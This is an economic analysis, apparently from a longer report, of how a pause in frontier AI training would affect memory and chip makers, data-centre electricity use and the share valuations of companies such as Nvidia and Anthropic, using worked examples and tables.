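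Nvidia's inventory gives little sign of a glut, because its value roughly doubled in the year to July 2026, to $31.6 billion, and so did sales. Its purchases are less reassuring. Nvidia had $92 billion of purchases due in the six months to January, while the goods it should sell in that period would cost it about $66 billion, based on its October results and its forecast for the next quarter. The difference could be stock for later sale or advance payment for factory capacity, and Nvidia would find it hard to recover the money spent on either if orders dried up.

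Contracts with guaranteed minimums discourage double ordering because the customer has to pay for the duplicates, but they may not prevent it entirely. Google, for example, can run many jobs on either Nvidia's chips or its own. If Nvidia and Google each reserve memory in good faith for the same future job, the memory makers have two firm contracts for one need.

### Whether memory is the most exposed

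Handy expects the biggest AI spenders to cut back at some point, and he thinks memory prices will then collapse to their 2024 levels. He told Lee that, if past cycles are a guide, memory makers' gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) could fall from above 80 percent to near zero in about two quarters.

A memory chip that sells for $10 at a margin of 80 percent costs $2 to make. If the margin fell to zero and the cost stayed the same, the price would fall to $2, a drop of 80 percent. This can happen in memory because competing products are much alike and most of the cost is the factory, so a company with spare capacity will accept almost any price that covers its materials and power. Nvidia also keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, but its customers have invested in software written for its chips and cannot replace them as easily as they can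 replace memory.

The new contracts make the outcome less certain. If 65 percent of Samsung's memory sales were under contract at fixed prices and the price of the rest fell by 80 percent, its memory revenue would fall by 28 percent. If the contract prices followed the market, revenue would fall by 80 percent. Handy's forecast is based on earlier booms, and it may be too pessimistic if contracts now bind customers more tightly.

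Handy was talking about a general fall in AI spending, while a pause would stop training in particular. Memory makers would lose less from a pause than from a general fall, because running models for customers also requires high-bandwidth memory.

To write each token, a processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. A fairly small model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If high-bandwidth memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the processor can read the whole model about 114 times a second. With ordinary server memory, at perhaps 500 gigabytes a second, it could read the model only about seven times a second. A processor can handle many customers' requests during each reading, but if the memory were slow, a faster processor would still spend much of its time waiting for data.

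Training the same model takes more memory, because the chips must hold the calculations that determine how to adjust the parameters as well as the parameters themselves. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model, not counting the text it is learning from. That data has to be spread over several chips, whose memory must also be fast enough to keep their processors busy.

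Serving a model takes more memory when tasks are long. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a typical model of this size, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. A short chat of 2,000 tokens needs about 0.7 gigabytes, while an agent that has built up 100,000 tokens of code and error messages needs about 33 gigabytes. Once the model is loaded, a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory has room for about 330 such chats but only six such agents.

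If a pause shifted computing power from training to agents, each chip would still need all its memory and might benefit from more. While an agent waits for a program to finish, servers can also move its intermediate results to ordinary memory or flash storage, which creates demand for both. SanDisk, which makes flash storage, has already signed up customers for about two-thirds of its supply in its 2028 fiscal year, according to Park. Better software could reduce these needs even during a pause, since developers keep finding ways to store intermediate results in less space.

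Memory is therefore probably the part of the supply chain most exposed to a general fall in AI spending, at least in terms of prices. The evidence does not support the claim that memory makers have more to lose than other chip suppliers from a halt to training alone.

### Phones and computers

A pause might help buyers of phones and laptops, including people who have never used AI, because making high-bandwidth memory for AI chips leaves less factory capacity for ordinary memory. Memory makers use similar factories for both, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up roughly three times as much of a wafer. If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory switches 12 percent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it loses 12 units of ordinary memory and gains only four units of high-bandwidth memory.

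Nvidia, which also sells graphics chips for home computers, said that high prices for memory and for whole systems had held back consumer PC sales in the quarter to July 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *Cloud AI absorbs resources as non-AI semiconductors face prolonged downturn* that consumer technology prices have abruptly stopped falling after many years of decline. Duncan Meldrum, an economist at Hilltop Economics, warned at an industry conference that the shift of growth towards AI was putting more pressure on the rest of the chip market.

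Memory makers can switch factories from AI memory back to ordinary memory, though this takes time. If AI orders fell, they might therefore keep production fairly high. But the extra supply would push down the price of ordinary memory, spreading the fall to a market where they make many of their other sales. Phone makers would benefit from the lower prices.

### What the suppliers expected

Chip suppliers were mostly unconcerned when Amodei called for slower progress. A memory company official told Park that customers were still asking for more and that there was no sign of anyone cutting orders. Bank of America called the debate short-term "noise" compared with the long-term trend in AI investment. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who expected demand to keep rising.

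Park's *Broadcom's CEO Rejects the AI Slowdown Argument* (2026, in Korean) reports that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, kept his forecast that the company's sales of AI chips would reach $115 billion in its 2027 fiscal year and $230 billion in 2028. He expected demand from both training and inference to keep growing. His forecast assumes that training continues, so it is not an estimate of what Broadcom would sell if a law stopped training.

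All these people spoke within days of an essay that asked for a slower pace, and most of them sell chips or work with companies that do. Orders under multiyear contracts are also among the last to change. The memory contracts cover ordinary servers and phones as well as AI, as Park notes, so they overstate how much future AI demand the industry has secured.

Kwon (2026), in *Will Anthropic's "AI Brake" Shake Demand for Samsung and SK Memory?* (in Korean), suggests that it would be better to watch whether Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta cut their spending on data centres, and whether Nvidia and other chip designers lower their production plans. By November Nvidia had instead increased its supply commitments, by $111 billion in the quarter that included the September debate. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, it also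 raised its growth forecast for its 2028 fiscal year from 70 to about 75 percent. Nvidia was risking its own money by then, so its view deserves more weight than a comment to a reporter, but these decisions may show only that Nvidia did not believe a pause would happen.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that AI developers would account for about a quarter of the company's business next year, and that other customers could use the chips if a developer changed its plans. Nvidia's revenue for the current fiscal year comes to about $424 billion, counting three reported quarters and its forecast for the fourth. Growth of 75 percent would take that to $741 billion next year. If a pause led developers to buy nothing, and nobody replaced them, the total would be $556 billion, still 31 percent more than this year.

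A pause would also affect the other customers. Many of them buy chips to rent to AI developers, and it is unclear how much of that business Kress included in her quarter. Developers with idle chips would compete for the same customers, who might then need to buy fewer chips themselves. But developers would be unlikely to stop buying altogether, because most would still need newer and more efficient chips to serve users.

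### Chips made during a pause

One objection to pausing training without limiting chip production is that chips would pile up, and when the pause ended developers could use them all at once for training runs far larger than any before. Progress would then be unusually fast, perhaps fast enough to make up most of the lost time. Writers on AI safety often call such a stockpile a **hardware overhang**.

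The size of the stockpile depends on how many chips people buy during the pause. The table shows how many chips would exist after two years in the earlier example, where the pause frees 35 of 100 chips and a fifth of all chips wear out each year.

| | Chips that can train models | All AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 400 | 400 |
| Pause, with chip production unrestricted | 260 | 260 |
| Pause, with all new chips inference-only | 64 | 260 |
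| Pause, with no new AI chips | 64 | 64 |

If chip production were unrestricted, developers and cloud companies would have 2.6 times as many chips as when the pause began, so training could advance quickly once it ended. But they would have 35 percent fewer chips than without a pause, because they would have ordered fewer. Most of the chips would also be serving paying customers. Developers might move some back to training, since before the pause they used most of their computing power for research even though customers wanted more.

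AI could therefore progress faster after the pause than before it without getting ahead of where it would have been with no pause. To get ahead, researchers would have to make better use of the chips than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they had spent two years improving their methods. Even with enough chips, catching up would still take time, because researchers often need the results of one experiment to design the next, and a training run many times larger than any before is likely to go wrong in new ways.

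The objection is stronger for a pause with a known end date. If developers knew that training would resume in January 2029, they would want chips ready by then and would have to order some a year or two earlier. Orders would fall less than in the simple example, and the stockpile would be larger. An open-ended pause gives developers much less reason to buy chips they are not allowed to use for training.

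Stopping the production of AI chips would prevent a stockpile but cause a shortage. In the example, customers and permitted research would need 260 chips after two years and have only 64. AI would become scarce and expensive, much as it would under a long moratorium on data centres, and few firms could extend it to more of their staff. Chipmakers would lose nearly all their AI sales, and could not quickly restore production if suppliers had closed lines or switched them to other products.

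Krueger's plan for inference-only chips avoids much of this. Serving could keep growing while the number of chips able to train models shrank. Memory makers and TSMC could continue much as before, because the new chips would still need processors and fast memory. Nvidia and Broadcom would have to redesign their products, and might be left with parts ordered for the old designs. When the pause ended, developers would have to order training chips again and wait for them, which would slow the rebound.

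## Data centres and electricity

At the start of a pause, many data centres would be half built and their owners would already have signed power contracts, so electricity use would change little at first. The larger effect would come later, from sites that companies decided not to build.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

The rated power of a data centre is the most electricity its computing equipment can draw at one moment. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had 946 megawatts of such equipment. To get from there to a year's consumption takes two more numbers. One is the overhead, the ratio of the whole site's electricity use to that of its computing equipment. An overhead of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting add 20 percent. The other is the average load, the share of its rated power that the equipment draws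 over the year. With an overhead of 1.2 and an average load of 80 percent,

946 MW × 1.2 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8 million megawatt-hours, or 8 terawatt-hours (TWh)

That is about as much as 700,000 American homes use. The estimate depends on the assumed overhead and load. The site would use 5.5 TWh with an overhead factor of 1.1 and a load of 60 percent, and 10.4 TWh with a factor of 1.4 and a load of 90 percent.

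If half the chips had been doing research and a pause left them idle, they would still draw perhaps 20 percent of their maximum power. The average load would fall from 80 to 50 percent, and consumption would fall from 8 to 5 TWh.

Chatbot questions alone would never use all the capacity that training left free at such a site, but tasks for agents might. A chatbot question to a frontier model takes about 0.34 watt-hours, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the work of the International Energy Agency (IEA). At 80 percent load, the site could answer about 53 billion questions a day, more than six for every person alive. The agency roughly estimates that a demanding task for an agent takes about 50 watt-hours, so the site could complete about 360 million of those a day.

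### Current use and projections

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at data centres built for AI grew by 50 percent and made up roughly a third of the total. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Data centres built for AI would use about half of that 950 TWh.

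Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States, about 4.5 percent, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), which the Department of Energy backed, gives a central estimate of 11.8 percent for 2030. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives a similar range of 9 to 17 percent, according to Energy Central. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* projects electricity use in 2050, but only for servers, without their cooling.

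| Source | What it covers | Central projection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, 2030 | 950 TWh | – |
| IEA's *Energy demand from AI* | World, 2035 | About 1,170 TWh | 700 to 1,700 TWh |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | US, 2030 | 11.8% of electricity | 9.5 to 15.3% |
| EIA | US servers, 2050 | – | 446 to 818 TWh |

These projections differ from one another by more than a short pause would change them. In 2025 the IEA projected that US data centres would use about 425 TWh in 2030, 240 TWh more than in 2024. Berkeley's 11.8 percent comes to about 540 TWh, even if total US generation in 2030 is no higher than the EIA expects for 2027. The EIA's low projection for 2050, with cooling added, is about the same as Berkeley's for 2030.

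Berkeley and the IEA both base their estimates on expected shipments of computing equipment, so any error in the industry's plans carries over into their forecasts. The EIA also has to assume how long the boom will last. It assumes that the stock of AI servers will grow exponentially until at least 2040, as quoted by the American Public Power Association. In the EIA's high case, that growth continues to 2050 and computing becomes more efficient only at its historical rate, according to Utility Dive.

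None of these scenarios describes a frontier pause. The nearest is the IEA's Headwinds case, in which companies adopt AI more slowly than expected and local bottlenecks delay construction. Electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030 because more efficient equipment offsets the continued growth in AI use. This resembles a pause that discourages adoption, but it is a poor guide to one in which firms keep adopting AI while research stops, because the IEA does not model research and serving users separately. The IEA's High Efficiency case, at about 970 TWh in 2035, assumes the same demand for AI as the central case but less electricity per task. A ban that covered research into more efficient models would make that saving harder to achieve.

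### Training and serving as electrical loads

A grid operator would notice if a large site switched from training to serving customers, even if its yearly consumption hardly changed.

| | Training a frontier model | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Very large, because the chips constantly exchange data | Large or small, because each request needs only a few chips |
| Location | Wherever land and power are available | Often near cities |
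| Steadiness | Steady for weeks, with sharp swings within seconds | Smoother from second to second, but busier by day |
| Ability to shift in time | Can stop and resume from a saved copy | Live requests cannot wait, but long agent jobs often can |

Training causes sharp swings in load because thousands of chips calculate together, then all wait while they exchange results. The IEA finds that the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to protect the grid. Serving can cause swings too, but thousands of unrelated requests tend to even out. The larger problem with serving is that demand falls at night, when customers sleep. If the 946-megawatt site in the example were converted to serving and averaged 70 percent load for this reason, it would use 7 TWh a year instead of 8.

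Operators can pause training for a few hours when the grid is short of power, but they have little financial reason to. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is about $1 per kilowatt for every hour, whether or not the capacity is used. Leaving a kilowatt idle for an hour saves perhaps 8 cents of electricity. An operator might still accept occasional interruptions in return for a quicker grid connection.

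Distance is less of an obstacle to conversion than the table might suggest. Sending data 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back takes about a hundredth of a second, while a chatbot takes several seconds to answer. Most of the largest sites are also near cities. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) found that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

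The IEA also concludes that AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". This can be true even though Anthropic spends heavily on research, because frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

### The first year of a pause

The strictest pause might free up to 35 percent of the world's AI computing power, by the earlier estimate. AI sites use about a third of data-centre electricity, so the freed chips would account for about 12 percent of it. If they all sat idle, still drawing a quarter of their usual power, data centres would use about 9 percent less electricity. At the 2025 growth rate, new demand would offset this drop in little more than six months.

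The real fall would almost certainly be smaller, because owners would cut prices so that customers would use at least some of the idle chips. Data centres due to open during the year would still open, because their owners have already bought most of what goes into them.

A pause would hardly change national electricity forecasts. The EIA's November 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts that US power stations will generate 2.7 percent more in 2026 and 1.2 percent more in 2027. It attributes the slower growth in 2027 partly to a milder summer, so the weather could easily hide the effect of a pause. The effect would be more noticeable in some states, such as Virginia, where Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, expect data centres to use 39 to 57 percent of electricity by 2030.

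### After three to five years

By 2030, companies could have abandoned sites that were still only planned in 2027. The table gives three rough outcomes, assuming that without a pause AI sites would grow by about 25 percent a year, as in the IEA's central projection, and that other data centres develop as the agency expects.

| Growth of AI data centres | All data centres in 2030 (TWh) | Difference from central projection |
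|---|---|---|
| As the IEA projects | 950 | – |
| One year behind | About 860 | −10% |
| Stops after 2028, once builders finish current sites | About 785 | −17% |

Even in the last row, data centres use about 60 percent more electricity than in 2025. Consumption would fall below today's level only if companies shut down sites they had already built.

Companies could most easily drop the projects they have barely started. Slow grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired plants, and Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of these for American data centres. The IEA says only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building, and it expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030. Such a plant is a poor investment if its data centre never opens. To be reliable, it needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site uses, and without a grid connection it has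 no other customer.

Turbine makers are less exposed to a pause. *The IEA Weighs in* reports a wait of about five years for a gas turbine, and notes that data centres did not directly cause the surge in orders. If an AI company gave up its place in the queue, a utility would probably take it. Small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants depend more on demand from AI. Data-centre companies have agreements covering about 45 gigawatts of small reactors, nearly all still to be built. Some of these agreements are conditional, and buyers could leave those cheaply.

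During a pause, a grid connection would keep its value as long as somebody wanted to serve AI models, run ordinary cloud software or open a factory. Cancelled applications for grid connections would be a poor measure of lost demand. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts, while the state's record peak demand was 85 gigawatts. Developers would never have built much of the requested capacity, even without a pause.

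### Who pays for an unused power plant

If a data-centre company built a power plant for itself, the company and its lenders bear the loss. If it signed a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a generator's output, it usually still has to pay the agreed price. It can resell the power and lose only the difference between the agreed price and the market price. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that such agreements will probably cover more than half of data centres' electricity demand by 2027.

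A pause could raise other customers' bills if a utility has built for a data centre and recovers the cost from all its customers. Suppose the power plant and lines for one data centre cost $200 million a year, and the utility has a million other customers. After a pause, the data centre uses half the power it had reserved. If it pays only for what it uses, the other customers must pay the remaining $100 million a year, or $100 each, unless the utility can sell the spare power elsewhere.

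Regulators can prevent most of this shortfall with a minimum charge. Ohio's regulators approved rules in 2025 that make new data centres supplied by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. In the example, that would cut the shortfall to $30 million, or $30 per customer. But a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, well after the charge ends, and the charge gives little protection if the company that owes it goes bankrupt.

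Household electricity bills could rise or fall during a pause. Less demand from data centres would lower prices where power is scarce. But where there is already plenty, losing a large customer would leave the others paying more of the fixed costs of power plants and lines.

### Limits on building

In November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states. MacCarthy and Klaus report that 40 went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

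Some states may go further and pause data-centre construction. Krueger recounts that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on building data centres. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the same demand and won re-election. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41 percent of planned US capacity is in states backing a pause in construction, and another that about half of proposed AI capacity is vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Developers may still win approval later or move to another county, so neither figure is a forecast of cancellations. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* mentions $160 billion of American projects that developers still planned to start in the last quarter of 2026.

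Texas had already temporarily stopped connecting new data-centre projects to its grid. The EIA still expected the region that includes Texas to add more to US electricity sales than any other region, so a halt to new connections can take a while to affect consumption.

Krueger argues that voters wanted a pause in AI itself, but a moratorium on new data centres would not even stop computing power from growing, because owners can put better chips into existing sites. The IEA finds that leading AI chips do 30 to 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year with the newest ones, a fixed power supply could eventually support about 35 percent more computing each year. Chipmakers would still have steady sales of replacement chips, but these would be much lower than the sales they are planning for.

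The supply of computing power might still fall short of what customers want. If the amount they wanted at today's prices doubled in a year while supply grew by 35 percent, the price would have to rise by 48 percent to balance the two, assuming a price elasticity of demand of one, or by 30 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. Training would also become more expensive, as MacCarthy and Klaus expect, because using chips for training would mean forgoing that higher price from customers.

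A pause and a moratorium would partly offset each other if a government imposed both. The chips freed by the pause would last about 21 months if the pause freed half the chips, the moratorium held growth in computing power to 35 percent a year, and customers' needs doubled annually. After that, customers would face a shortage.

### AI investment and US growth

Cancelling data centres would also reduce economic output, but by less than the data centres would have cost. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. When an American company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported servers, investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so GDP rises by $40.

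Estimates of how much AI investment added to US growth in 2025 differ widely, depending on what they count and whether they subtract imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of the year. His figure includes equipment and software unrelated to AI, and it does not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, allowed for imports and concluded that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025.

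The IEA put spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by 75 percent, or about $300 billion, in 2026. If three-quarters of the increase was spent in the United States and 60 percent of that amount went on imports, the increase would have added about $90 billion to American output, or roughly 0.3 percent of GDP. Both shares are guesses, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Part of the increase also reflects higher memory chip prices, which add nothing to real output.

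Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. If the companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, they would add nothing to growth. If they cut spending by 30 percent, the direct loss would be about 0.2 percent of GDP under the same assumptions. Growth would then be about half a percentage point lower than if spending had provided the same boost as in 2026. That would be a noticeable slowdown but probably not a recession on its own, though lost construction wages and falling share prices could make it worse. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would lose more relative to the size of their economies.

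## What the prices of AI companies assume

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. An AI company's share price may therefore fall as soon as a pause looks likely, even if its customers would notice no difference for a year. The size of the fall depends on how much of the price reflects expected growth, and how much of that growth investors think requires better models.

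### Why growth matters so much

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders an amount *D* next year and raise it at a rate *g* every year after that. Shareholders want a yearly return of *r*, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) dollars to them now. If *r* is greater than *g*, all the future payouts together are worth

price = *D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

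With a required return of 9 percent and growth of 5 percent, the price is 25 times next year's payout (1/0.04). If growth is 4 percent, the price is 20 times the payout (1/0.05), which is 20 percent lower even though next year's payout is the same. With no growth, the price is about 11 times the payout.

A rise in the required return from 9 to 10 percent has the same effect as that loss of growth. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that bond yields reached their highest level in a decade in autumn 2026. Some of the recent fall in AI shares may therefore be due to higher yields rather than to anything about AI.

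AI companies are growing much faster than 5 percent, so their prices depend even more on the distant future. Suppose a company will pay out $1 billion next year, and that its payouts will then grow by 30 percent a year until the tenth year and by 4 percent a year afterwards. If investors require a 9 percent return, the company is worth $116 billion, of which $93 billion comes from payouts after the tenth year. The table compares two ways in which a pause might change investors' expectations.

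| | Value ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 116 | – |
| Payouts stay at $1 billion for two extra years, then grow as before | 100 | −14% |
| Payouts grow by 20% a year instead of 30% until the tenth year | 60 | −48% |

A two-year pause that only postponed growth would cost shareholders about a seventh of their investment. They would lose far more if the pause led them to expect the AI business to grow more slowly over the next decade, for example because they thought governments would extend the pause.

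### Today's prices and the late 1990s

The simplest way to compare companies is to divide their market value by a year's revenue or profit. The table does this for some leading companies of the internet boom and for the four groups that a pause would affect: model developers, chipmakers, hyperscalers and neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out computing power built for AI). Each ratio is based on a share price and the company's accounts for the financial year in which that price was recorded.

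| Company | Date of price | Value ($ billion) | Value ÷ revenue | Value ÷ profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 1999 | 600 | 26 | 64 |
| Amazon | December 1999 | 26 | 16 | Loss |
| Cisco | March 2000 | 555 | 29 | About 200 |
| Anthropic (developer) | November 2026 | 1,500 | At most 30 | Loss |
| Nvidia (chips) | November 2026 | 4,200 | 10 | About 18 |
| Amazon (hyperscaler) | December 2025 | 2,470 | 3 | 32 |
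| CoreWeave (neocloud) | December 2025 | 36 | 7 | Loss |

Anthropic's ratio assumes that it earns at least as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third. Nvidia's value is based on its closing share price of $173.73 just before Jensen Huang's brief resignation in November, as reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). The estimate of Nvidia's net profit assumes that it is 56 percent of revenue, as it was in the quarter to October 2025. The Amazon and CoreWeave prices are a year old, so they are only a rough guide to current prices.

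Cisco, which made equipment for connecting computers to the internet, is the usual comparison for Nvidia. Cisco's revenue in its 2002 financial year was $18.9 billion, the same as at the peak of the boom in 2000, but by October 2002 its shares had lost more than 85 percent of their value. Investors had stopped expecting sales to grow much, and the shares did not return to their old record until December 2025.

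Nvidia's shares trade at 18 times earnings, a far lower multiple than Cisco's did. If Nvidia paid out all its profit, that price would be fair even if profit grew only about 3 percent a year. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75 percent next year. Investors therefore seem to doubt that today's profits will last, and a pause is one thing that could reduce them.

A low price-to-earnings multiple doesn't protect investors if profits collapse, which is a particular danger with memory chips. If a memory maker earns $50 billion a year for two more years and $10 billion a year after that, it is worth about $180 billion at a 9 percent return, or less than four times its current profit. An investor who paid eight times profit would have paid more than twice what the company was worth. Micron has already sold three-quarters of its 2027 production, according to Deutscher, so its value probably depends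 more on profits in later years than on next year's.

Hyperscalers' profits can also be misleading because they can include gains on shares in AI companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of the $77.7 billion it earned in all of 2025. Such a gain makes a company's shares look cheap relative to its profit, but the company would have to record a loss if a pause lowered Anthropic's price.

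### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so investors can now compare a leading developer's price with its accounts. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in the spring, when it overtook OpenAI for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). The last column below shows each valuation divided by the company's annualised revenue, which was about $47 billion in May and $68 billion in the third quarter.

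| Date | Basis of valuation | Value ($ billion) | Value ÷ annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Private funding round | 965 | 21 |
| Late October | Value expected before the sale | 1,800 to 2,000 | 26 to 29 |
| 11 November | Planned price of $70 to $78 a share | 1,400 | 21 |
| 18 November | Final offer price of $83 | 1,500 | 22 |
| 19 November | Close of first day, $97.17 | 1,750 | 26 |

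The October figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The next two come from *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), and the last comes from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026). Within a week, Anthropic's shares were trading below the offer price.

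After the drop from $2 trillion, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had planned and at about the same multiple of revenue as in May, so investors were still paying for a great deal of growth. MacCarthy and Klaus had taken the drop as a sign that investors no longer expected AI use to keep growing exponentially.

We can estimate how much growth a price of $1.5 trillion requires. An investor who bought at that price, wants a return of 9 percent a year and receives no dividends for five years needs the company to be worth about $2.3 trillion by 2031. If the company is then valued at 25 times its annual profit, it must earn $92 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $370 billion, which means growth of 40 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 40 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but $370 billion is nearly as much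 as Nvidia will take in this year.

Anthropic's profits are close to zero by most measures. Nolan reports that it had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of this to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could convert into shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

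Accounting differences can distort comparisons with other developers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. If a customer pays $100 and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue. A developer that reported only the $80 it received would look more expensive relative to revenue, despite earning the same amount. OpenAI's valuation was higher relative to revenue a year earlier. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, or 38 times the $13.07 billion of revenue that capefearadvisors reports for that year.

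### The case that prices are too high

In the most widely quoted estimate, the research firm Gartner (2026) calculated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. That shortfall could expose more than $3.5 trillion of their spending to impairment, which means writing down equipment that can no longer earn back its cost.

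Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, puts capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, with no more than 30 percent of AI revenue going to pay for it. The rest of the revenue goes to companies that sell models, software and services. Hong also has AI revenue reaching $4.4 trillion by 2030. That must be the figure for 2030 alone, because the $3.6 trillion available for capital spending is 30 percent of $12 trillion in total revenue.

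The $4.9 trillion gap overstates the shortfall, because equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. A fairer test would count only the equipment value used up by the end of 2030. If spending rises steadily from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, in line with Gartner's totals, and equipment lasts five years, that value will be about $3.6 trillion. If Gartner's revenue forecast is right, revenue would just cover this amount and leave nothing for electricity, staff or shareholders, so the spending would still not pay for itself by 2030.

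Another concern is that AI companies finance one another. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Nvidia, Micron, Google and Microsoft, had bought $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $114.5 billion with Google, according to Almazora. Until outside customers pay for all of this computing power, as they may well eventually do, a supplier's investment in its own customer makes demand look stronger than it is, and a fall in the customer's share price hurts both companies. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has published a bulletin on such circular relationships.

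Officials had already warned about prices in October 2025. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The same week Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years before. Neither she nor the committee predicted when prices would fall.

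### The reply

Nvidia was worth $5 trillion at the end of October 2025. By the following autumn, its quarterly revenue had doubled and its share price had fallen about 16 percent, so its shares cost less than half as much relative to sales. The business kept growing, as optimistic investors had expected, but the lower share price lends some support to those who thought Nvidia was overpriced in 2025.

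The leading developers also have real customers, unlike many internet companies of the 1990s. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. He also calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment.

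Forecasts of AI demand have often been too low. Memory makers underestimated it so badly two years ago that they still cannot meet it. If Gartner has also underestimated it, its gap could shrink quickly, because a revenue forecast for 2030 is very sensitive to growth. Over four years, revenue grows 16-fold if it doubles every year, but only about fivefold if it grows by 50 percent a year.

Fast growth alone does not justify a high price, though, since Cisco was growing by more than 50 percent a year when its share price peaked. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, on the assumption that its growth will continue. ABC News reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company needs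 yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending on computing, and could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

### How much depends on better models

Buyers of AI shares are paying for at least two kinds of growth. Existing models could spread to more users and tasks, and new models could do work that current ones cannot. A pause would stop only the second kind, but share prices do not show how much of a company's value depends on each.

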